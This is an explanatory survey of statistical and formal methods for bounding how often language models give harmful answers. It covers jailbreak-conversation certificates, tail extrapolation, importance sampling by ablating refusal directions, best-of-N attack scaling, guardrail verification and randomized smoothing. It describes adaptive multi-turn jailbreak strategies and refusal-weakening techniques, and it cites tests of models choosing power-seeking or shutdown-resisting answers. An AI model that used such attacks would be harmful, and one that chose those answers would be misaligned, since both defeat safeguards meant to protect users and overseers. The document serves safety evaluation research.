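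The tester represents an infinite family of distributions with a finite set. In Wu and colleagues' example, a prompt is a string of k bits, and each bit is independently 1 with probability θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Changing θ by a small amount changes the distribution by at most k times that amount, so a grid of θ values spaced ε/(2k) apart is fine enough. When k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the grid has 20,001 distributions, but one sample shared among them needs only about 13 times as many queries as testing a single distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors. The χ²-radius of the grid grows only like √k, so the number of queries is of order √k · log(k/(εδ))/ε².

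The tester has to know every distribution well enough to calculate the weights, and Wu and colleagues assume she does. She can calculate them when a program generates the prompts. For real users, she would need to know how likely each group is to write a particular prompt, and nobody has those probabilities.

### Certificates for conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the Clopper–Pearson method to conversations in which a user works towards a dangerous answer over several turns. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 on chemical and biological weapons and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but less harmful questions. Each conversation consisted of five different questions from this list, so each goal had about nine billion possible conversations.

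They defined four ways of choosing the questions at random. One picked them independently and sometimes added a jailbreak. Two moved between questions with similar meanings, and one of these ended close to the harmful goal. The fourth adapted to the model's replies, so the next question was likely to be closer to the goal if the model answered and further away if it refused. They sampled 50 conversations for each goal and method, and GPT-4o judged whether any answer revealed the harmful information.

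The table shows results for the adaptive method. Each entry gives the median lower and upper ends of the 95% intervals across the goals in that category.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0.0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.6% to 40.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
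| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2% to 73.5% | 56.5% to 83.0% |

Each underlying interval estimates the probability that a conversation drawn by that method, from that goal's list of 100 questions, contains at least one answer that GPT-4o would judge harmful. It doesn't account for other questions, longer conversations or GPT-4o's mistakes. The confidence level applies to each interval separately. With 68 goals and four methods, there are 272 intervals per model, and up to about 14 of them can be expected to be wrong. The ranges in the table are medians of endpoints, so they aren't 95% intervals for any single probability.

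If 50 conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 7.1%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 370 conversations without a failure for every goal and method. These certificates are therefore better for showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with randomly chosen questions and occasional jailbreaks, the median lower bound on the failure rate was 72%. Because p\* can't be smaller than an average, a valid lower bound on the average is also a lower bound on the worst case among those conversations.

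*Lumos* (2025) makes such tests easier to specify. It provides a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, including those used for these conversations. The system then draws independent samples and calculates the Clopper–Pearson interval.

### Attackers choose their own prompts

The main objection to certifying the failure rate μ under D is that attackers search for prompts that make the model fail instead of drawing them from D. After 3,000 queries without a failure, up to 0.1% of prompts drawn from D may still fail every time, and once an attacker shares one, other users' prompts stop following D as well.

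A bound on μ gives some protection against a limited change in the distribution. If no prompt is more than c times as common among attackers as it is under D, their average failure rate is at most cμ. With μ at most 0.1% and c = 10, the rate is at most 1%. For an attacker who sends a single prompt x every time, c is 1/D(x), and the bound becomes

p(x) ≤ μ/D(x).

An upper bound on the failure rate μ under a distribution D limits the failure rate on a single prompt x only if x's probability under D is greater than the bound. Almost no individual prompt is that likely, and a jailbreak that nobody has thought of yet certainly isn't.

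Wang and colleagues reply that the tester can include the attacker in the distribution. Their adaptive method changes its questions in response to refusals, and they allow for a second language model that rewrites prompts during the conversation. Each complete attack counts as one draw, so the statistics remain valid however the attacker adapts within it. They also argue that the space of possible conversations is so large that any language model will produce a catastrophic answer in at least one of them. Testing whether such a conversation exists would then give the same result for every model, while the probability of reaching one can distinguish a model that resists most attacks from one that fails against half of them.

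The argument for certifying a failure rate under a stated distribution is convincing for comparing models and for estimating the harm from attackers who use known methods. It is weaker for harms so severe that one success is too many, because an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts may be enough for a determined group. A certificate against one simulated attacker also doesn't guarantee safety against another with a better method.

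The tester could add more attackers and, as long as their prompts overlap, use Wu and colleagues' method to cover them all with one set of queries. But a family that includes every possible attacker also includes the single-prompt distributions that earlier ruled out covering p\*, and its χ²-radius is at least N − 1.

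## The case for extrapolating from the tail

A bound on μ doesn't tell a developer how bad the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. If she tests 1,000 prompts and her users send a hundred million, they will almost certainly send worse prompts than any she tested. Supporters of extrapolation think she can still get warning from her small test. They score how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt, look at how the highest scores rise as prompts get rarer, and extend that trend to the size of the deployment.

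### What p(x) shows before anything fails

A single judged answer is either a pass or a failure, so when failures are rare, most tests find none, even on models whose failure probabilities differ greatly. Suppose a tester tries two models on the same 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each. On the first model, p(x), the probability that prompt x produces a failure, is one in a trillion for every prompt. On the second, the ten worst prompts have values between one in a million and one in 10,000. Both tests will almost certainly find no failures. Measuring p(x) itself would show that the second model is much closer to failing and that a few of its prompts are much worse than the rest.

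Measuring p(x) takes little computation when only one particular text counts as a failure. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens gives the chance that the model will write exactly that text. Jones and colleagues used this shortcut for most of their experiments. For each dangerous substance, they chose a fixed sentence that names a key ingredient or step. The shortcut requires access to the model's token probabilities, and it misses harmful answers that use other words. For a broader definition of failure, the tester has to sample many answers to each prompt.

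### Fitting the line

Let m be the number of prompts in the test and n the number in the deployment, all drawn independently from D. Logarithms are natural. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure p(x) for each of the m prompts.
2. Convert each value to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)). The score is about −2.6 when p(x) is 10⁻⁶ and 0.37 when it is 0.5, and it grows without limit as p(x) approaches 1.
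3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of all prompts that score above ψ, at each of them. The usual estimate for the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points by least squares: log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the score Q(n) that one prompt in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

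By definition, S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues write the last formula with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it and appears to be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses log n + b.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Between these two points, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. A straight line in ψ means it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in rarity, to 6.1 at one in 10,000 and 4.1 at one in 100,000. At that last point, p = e^(−4.1), or about 0.017. The worst prompt in the test therefore drew a failure about once in 10,000 answers, while the forecast for the worst prompt in a deployment a hundred times larger is about once in 60. In the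 formula, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. With the printed sign, the same a and b would give a p of 0.996 at one in 100,000 and 0.986 at one in 100, where the measured value was 10⁻⁶.

The same line also gives the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds any chosen level, and the chance that at least one of n sampled answers is a failure. In the example, 100,000 queries would have a little over a 10% chance of producing a failure, although the worst prompt among them probably fails less than 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high when no single prompt failed often.

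### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that if the suitably rescaled maximum of n independent draws converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, that limit belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers tails that fall off as slowly as a power law, and the Weibull family covers distributions with a finite upper limit. Many distributions in between, including the normal, lead to the Gumbel family.

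A Gumbel variable with centre c and scale s exceeds x with probability

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − c)/s)).

When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−t) is close to t for small t, log S(x) is close to −(x − c)/s, a straight line with slope −1/s.

Jones and colleagues explain by analogy why the scores might behave this way. In training, the logarithm of a language model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. The loss on a target text is −log p, and trying more prompts is a kind of optimisation, so the logarithm of −log p for the best prompt might fall linearly with log n. They offer this as intuition and rely on experiments for evidence.

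The theorem doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range of a forecast. Normally distributed scores belong to the Gumbel family, but their log S keeps bending downwards, so a line fitted at one depth overestimates scores further into the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the line also fails for lognormal, power-law and bounded tails.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each, then removed any prompt that contained the key word of the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

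The table compares the straight line with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal curve to all m scores and reads the expected maximum from it. That curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts, whereas the line uses only the ten worst. Average errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p(x), for a fixed harmful text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
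| Share of prompts above a threshold, for a key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, for a fixed harmful text | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p(x), for misaligned multiple-choice answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest p(x) were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the straight line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the log-normal's by only 0.08.

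The last row comes from a different experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere under 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from an application's developer). Errors there were small partly because the probabilities were much larger. On questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal.

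A developer should worry most about forecasts that are too low. The straight line's forecast was below the actual highest p(x) 34% of the time, and the log-normal's was below it 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues assumed that an unbiased method would forecast too low 50% of the time. But Q(n) is the value that one prompt in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. Even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would therefore be too low about 63% of the time, so the line tended to forecast too high by more than a comparison with 50% suggests. Even if the line is exactly right, a developer who wants a value that the deployment will exceed only 5% of the time has to read it at about 20n instead of n, which raises the forecast in the worked example from 0.017 to 0.088.

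In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. The forecasts missed by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 when the highest value in the test was used as the forecast. When p(x) stayed below 0.5 throughout the test but rose above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was above 0.5 in three quarters of those cases.

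The forecasts were less useful for planning an attack. In 223 settings, a red team had to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

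These results support extrapolation by up to about three orders of magnitude when test and deployment prompts come from the same source. For each substance, one model wrote all the prompts from one set of instructions. Real users write more varied prompts, and predicting failures across billions of prompts would mean extrapolating several orders of magnitude further than Jones and colleagues checked.

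### Tails that a small test can't tell apart

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. Some come from noise, which occurs even when the tail is perfectly straight. The top score in a test is plotted at a fixed rarity, but its true rarity varies and, on a logarithmic scale, is on average greater than the plotted one. This makes forecasts from ten scores too high on average, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were so seldom too low. The slope is also uncertain, because ten scores from a straight tail can't determine it much more precisely than to within a third. In the worked example, a slope error of that size moves the forecast from 0.017 to anywhere between 0.005 and 0.044.

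If the tail curves, the line is too high or too low, depending on the direction of the curve. The worst errors occur when the deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. The table shows how much four models could differ even if they match at one in 100 and one in 1,000, as in the worked example. The first follows the line indefinitely. The second has normally distributed scores. The third follows the line until p(x) reaches its maximum of 0.001. The fourth also follows the line, except that one prompt in 20,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail 90% of the time.

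| Rarity of the prompt | Straight line | Normal scores | Ceiling at 0.001 | Rare kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| One in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| One in 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| One in a billion | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of missing the rare kind. When it does, the results match what the first model would have produced, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two models. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including at least one of the rare prompts.

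Something like this happens with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that each of eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for every model. In one sample, which they chose because its error was large, they used 250 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

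Their remedy is to fine-tune the model (train it further) to reduce the forecast's error on many simulated deployments, instead of changing the forecasting method. They tried this on a small language model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared error of the forecasts for new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training data included attacks of the same rare kind, so this doesn't show that a developer can prepare a model for a kind of prompt she doesn't know about.

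### Estimating very small probabilities

The forecasts need accurate values of p(x), and plain sampling supplies them slowly. If p(x) is 10⁻⁴, then 500 sampled answers contain no failure 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each verdict to correct for the alteration, as Wu and colleagues do when they sample prompts from a shared distribution. With k sampled answers y₁ to yₖ, the estimate is

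(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/P′(yᵢ),

where h is the judge's verdict and P and P′ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and altered models. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that the altered model can produce every answer that the original can.

Angell and colleagues altered the model by finding a direction in its internal activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and removing part of it, which weakens refusals. If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers with large weights dominate the estimate. To limit this, they blended the two models' token probabilities, or let the altered model write only the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that made the estimates vary least.

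The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough. This comparison can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as about one in eight million for one request to Llama-3.1-8B, because 10,000 plain samples would almost never contain an answer that rare. The method also requires access to the weights.

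Angell and colleagues used plain sampling to show how many requests have a small but non-zero p(x). They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, to five models. The first column shows how many replies were harmful when the model always picked its most likely next token, and the second shows how many requests drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Single most likely reply | At least one in 10,000 samples |
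|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would report at least one failure for 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. Olmo's figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its refusals. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for all five models, so the large differences in their results probably reflect real differences in behaviour.

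They also forecast the risk from unseen prompts, using the 7,725 paraphrases from their rewording experiment. They treated a random 30% as the test set and the rest as the deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with p(x) of at most τ, the chance that p(x) exceeds τ for at least one of n new prompts is 1 − F(τ)^n. For example, if p(x) exceeds τ for 1% of the test prompts, there is a 63% chance that it does so for at least one of 100 new prompts. The forecasts agreed well with the deployment data.

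This agreement is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it may seem. The formula uses the observed distribution and doesn't fit a tail, so if no test prompt exceeds τ, the forecast is zero for any n. Because the split was random, nearly every request in the deployment also had paraphrases in the test, so the forecasts were for new wordings of familiar requests. Even these forecasts took many measurements, because wording affects p(x) so much. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates of p(x) in Jones and colleagues' method, so that a judge's verdicts on whole answers would replace the fixed harmful texts.

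### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also keep trying to get an answer to one request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of a set of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in t attempts. Each attempt generates a new attack prompt, a new answer and a new verdict. Each request has its own success probability per attempt, θ, and the paper assumes that θ follows a beta distribution across requests. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, u and v.

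A request survives t attempts with probability (1 − θ)^t. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive, which for large t is approximately

[Γ(u + v)/Γ(v)] · t^(−u),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The tester makes s attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the u and v that make those counts most likely. The count for each request follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. If a share A of requests succeeded within s attempts, the forecast for t attempts is

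1 − (1 − A) · (s/t)^u.

For example, if 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and u is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 90%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, and the forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points, largely because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini with an attack that randomly changed letters in the prompt, 92.6% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, according to one judge. The beta-binomial forecast was 89.4%, and the simpler method's was 77.2%.

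This evidence covers only a tenfold extrapolation on a fixed set of requests, and the forecast concerns the opposite end of the distribution from p\*. The easiest requests succeed early and then stop affecting the curve, so the exponent u depends on how many requests have θ close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adversarial prompts can make the share of surviving requests fall exponentially instead of as a power of t, although the power law held for a stronger model.

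### A minimum share of prompts near the maximum

The straight-line forecast is a special case of a more general approach, which assumes that prompts close to the worst are not too rare. The theory of bandits with infinitely many arms states this assumption precisely. With too many arms to try, the gambler draws new ones at random and decides how often to play each. Here, the arms are prompts drawn from D. Let M be the highest failure probability that prompts from D reach, ignoring any set of prompts with zero probability. The assumption is that, for some positive constants c and β and all small ε,

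P(p(x) > M − ε) ≥ c · ε^β.

Suppose a random prompt has probability at least cε^β of having a failure rate within ε of the maximum, M. Then about 3/(cε^β) random prompts are enough for a 95% chance of including one within ε of M, regardless of N, the number of possible prompts. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, assume this lower bound together with an upper bound of the same form. They point out that this assumption is much less restrictive than smoothness, because it requires no notion of distance between arms (here, prompts).

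The tester must also work out which prompt it is, which takes on the order of 1/ε² answers per prompt if she sends every prompt equally often. *Beyond the Best* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of queries needed to estimate M when the noise in each answer has constant size. A tester who sends every prompt equally often needs on the order of ε^(−(2 + β)) queries. An adaptive tester, who drops prompts once they look clearly below the maximum, needs on the order of ε^(−max(β, 2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table gives these numbers for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants.

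| β | Equal number of queries per prompt | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 8 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |

Carpentier and Valko's rates for finding a bad prompt follow the same pattern. After n queries, the prompt chosen by the best method falls short of the maximum by about n^(−1/2) when β is below 2 and n^(−1/β) when it is above 2, again apart from logarithmic factors. Adaptive testing helps here because the assumption guarantees that a random sample will contain prompts worth testing further.

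Whether that sample is practical depends on the constants. The model with the four-token trigger satisfies the condition with M = 1, but only if c is at most 10⁻²⁰, so a tester would need about 3 × 10²⁰ random prompts. Carpentier and Valko show how to estimate β from the data when it is unknown. But their guarantees hold only when n is larger than a constant that depends on the distribution, and a tester who has never seen the rarest prompts can't tell whether n is large enough.

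Rearranging Jones and colleagues' line gives the share of prompts with failure probability above p as e^b · (−log p)^(−a). Near p = 1, −log p is close to 1 − p, so the share of prompts with failure probability within ε of 1 is about e^b · ε^(−a), which is the bandit condition with M = 1, β = −a and c = e^b. In the worked example, β is 5.7 and c is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so roughly one prompt in 10¹⁴ would produce a failure more than 90% of the time.

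The forecast approaches 1 as n grows, so if the line continued forever, M would be 1 for every model, however small its measured probabilities. The method therefore can't give an upper bound on p\* below 1. It forecasts the largest p(x) among a stated number of draws from D. An attacker who searches for prompts instead of drawing them from D may reach a much higher value in far fewer than n attempts.

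## The case for inspecting or constraining the model

The lower bounds apply to testers who see only a model's answers. Some researchers conclude that a guarantee about the worst prompt requires either inspecting the model's weights or building a system that makes certain failures impossible.

In principle, the worst-case failure rate p\* can be calculated from the model's weights, because they determine the probability of every answer to every prompt. But finding p(x) exactly for even one prompt means adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers, and if ten tokens are possible at each step, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers for a harmful one instead of sampling from it. To find p\*, a tester would have to repeat the exact calculation for all N prompts, so a practical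 method has to cover many prompts at once or avoid needing p\*.

### Propagating bounds through a network

Formal verification proves that a statement holds for every input in a set. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each coordinate of the input and works out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the network outputs their sum. (Neurons like these, which replace negative totals with zero, are called ReLUs.) Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. If only outputs above 2 count as failures, this calculation proves that none of the infinitely many inputs fails.

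The bound is valid but loose. The output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which never exceeds 1 because the two neurons can't both be positive. Interval propagation doesn't account for this, but the tester can by splitting the problem into two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, and bounding the output in each. But if k neurons could each be either zero or positive, there can be up to 2^k cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

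Solvers can often rule out many cases at once, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also provide fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody has found any, despite decades of research.

A small network can encode one of these problems, a logic puzzle called satisfiability. The goal is to find bits that satisfy every clause on a list. For the clause "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₃ is 1", a neuron computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which is 1 if the bits break the clause and 0 otherwise. A final neuron computes max(0, 1 − the number of broken clauses), which is 1 if the bits satisfy every clause and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any input makes the network output 1 therefore decides whether the puzzle has a solution. Whether any prompt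 makes a model fail is a question of the same form.

NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks, and a particular network may be easy to verify. In practice, language models are hard to verify because they are deep and take text as input. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact solvers can't handle deep transformers, and that approximate methods accumulate errors until their bounds are too loose to be useful. If each of 30 layers made the bounds twice as wide as necessary, the final bounds would be about a billion times too wide. Researchers verify image classifiers against small changes in pixel brightness, but text has no equivalent. Nobody has found a set of neighbouring token strings that both shares a meaning and is easy to analyse.

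### A certificate for the last layer of a guardrail

Kezins and colleagues avoided both difficulties by verifying only the last step of a guardrail classifier, a model that blocks text it judges harmful. The classifier's last internal representation of a text is a list x of d numbers. From x, the classifier computes the score σ(w·x + b), where w and b are weights and σ is an increasing function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. It blocks the text if the score is above a threshold τ.

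They ran 10,000 toxic texts through a classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, rotated to fit them closely. The lowest score in the box is always at one particular corner, where

z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

and lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's limits in direction i. If σ(z) is above τ, the classifier blocks every point in the box. The check takes a single pass through the d numbers, however large the rest of the model is.

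Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every classifier failed the check, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. To find out why, the researchers scored the toxic texts used to build the boxes. Some scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box that contains a text the classifier misses can't pass, and ordinary testing on the same texts would have found these misses.

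Their second method fits one or more Gaussian distributions (bell curves) to the points instead of a box. If x follows a Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix S, the score w·x + b is also Gaussian, with mean w·m + b and variance wᵀSw. The certified coverage is the probability that a random draw from the fitted distribution scores above τ. The table compares this coverage with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts.

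| Classifier | Threshold τ | Certified coverage | Toxic texts blocked, of 100 | Harmless texts blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |

The lower thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 are the highest that still blocked all 100 toxic texts, but they also blocked most harmless ones. BERT's 100% is rounded, because a bell curve has some probability below any threshold.

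Certified coverage is a share of the fitted distribution, not a share of prompts. The Llama classifier blocked every toxic test text but had a coverage of only 80%, which may reflect how poorly a bell curve fits its representations more than how many texts it misses. The region includes points that no text produces, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert a failing point back into text to check whether it is one of them. Harmful prompts can also fall outside the region. In a check with new toxic texts from the same dataset, a single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of them, and an attacker would be looking for prompts outside it. So even if a box passed, some harmful prompt might still get through every time.

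### Certificates from random edits

A developer can build a system that must treat similar prompts alike, a property that a black-box tester can't confirm. Randomized smoothing does this by replacing a detector's output on a prompt with its average output on many randomly edited copies. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to detectors of harmful prompts.

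The simplest version masks each token independently with probability β. Let f be the detector's score, between 0 and 1, and g(x) its average over all maskings of x. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of x to make x′. With probability β^d, the masking hides all d positions, so the masked copies of x and x′ are identical and get the same score. The other maskings contribute at most 1 − β^d to g(x) and at least 0 to g(x′). Therefore

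g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d).

If the right-hand side is at least the threshold τ, so is the smoothed score of every prompt that differs from x in at most d tokens. The certified radius is the largest d that meets this condition. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it also works for GPT-4o, whose weights outsiders can't see. Unlike bounds from interval propagation, this bound doesn't get looser as the network gets deeper.

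The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of replacements, d, grows. If the detector flags every masked copy of x and β is 0.1, then g(x′) is at least 0.1 after one replacement and at least 0.0001 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius would be zero. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which allows a radius of up to four. But a detector with that threshold has to block a prompt even if it flags only one masked copy in 22,000. They chose the threshold using harmless prompts from one benchmark, which doesn't establish how many false alarms it would cause in use. If the share of a prompt's copies that get flagged is right at the threshold, a defender would need to check about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag.

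Certification also takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues estimated g(x) from a million edited copies of each prompt and used a 99% lower confidence bound. In the masking example, if the detector flags every copy, a million copies are enough to certify a radius of four tokens, but 10,000 can certify only three. Each additional token requires roughly ten times as many copies.

A GPT-4o detector that swapped random tokens for others instead of masking them had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests. For a Llama-3-8B detector, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only the text after the first ten tokens, including padding the defender had added. This radius covers substitutions within the padded region, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector resists every added string of six tokens.

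For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, about 1.9 × 10¹² prompts lie within two substitutions. A million runs of the detector can cover all of them, which no black-box test could do for an unsmoothed detector. But these prompts are all close neighbours of one request, and most paraphrases change more than two tokens. A much larger radius wouldn't always be better. In Chen and colleagues' annotations, deleting about three well-chosen tokens was enough on average to remove a request's harmful meaning, and a detector that still blocked the result would be blocking a harmless prompt.

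A certificate gives a lower limit on a defence's robustness, while a successful attack gives an upper limit. Chen and colleagues also attacked several defences with full access to the model and the defence. Most of the deterministic defences, which handle a given prompt the same way every time, failed on nearly every request. The randomised defences appeared to resist most attacks, but Chen and colleagues suspect the randomness made failures harder to find without removing them. The guarantee for a randomised defence covers a few substitutions, and the defence's robustness beyond that is unknown.

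### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

A tester can use a model's internals to estimate how often failures happen, instead of proving that they can't. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small transformers with one, two or four layers. They drew each token of the prompt independently from a stated distribution and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually have missed the token.

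One approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the token and corrects for the bias this search introduces. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any such prompt. In its more accurate version, the tester records the model's last activations on n prompts, splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the prompts, and assumes that the parts are independent. She can then combine every first part with every second part to get n² artificial activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 prompts, and count how many would produce the token. Both approaches outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

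Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that don't search for inputs. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input with a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. This estimate is reasonable but unproven, and a hidden pattern in the hash could make it wrong.

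Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that has since produced estimates without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (simple networks of fully connected layers) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method goes through the network layer by layer, like interval propagation, but tracks an approximate probability distribution instead of a range. It records means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial neurons, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of about the network's width when the target error is small enough.

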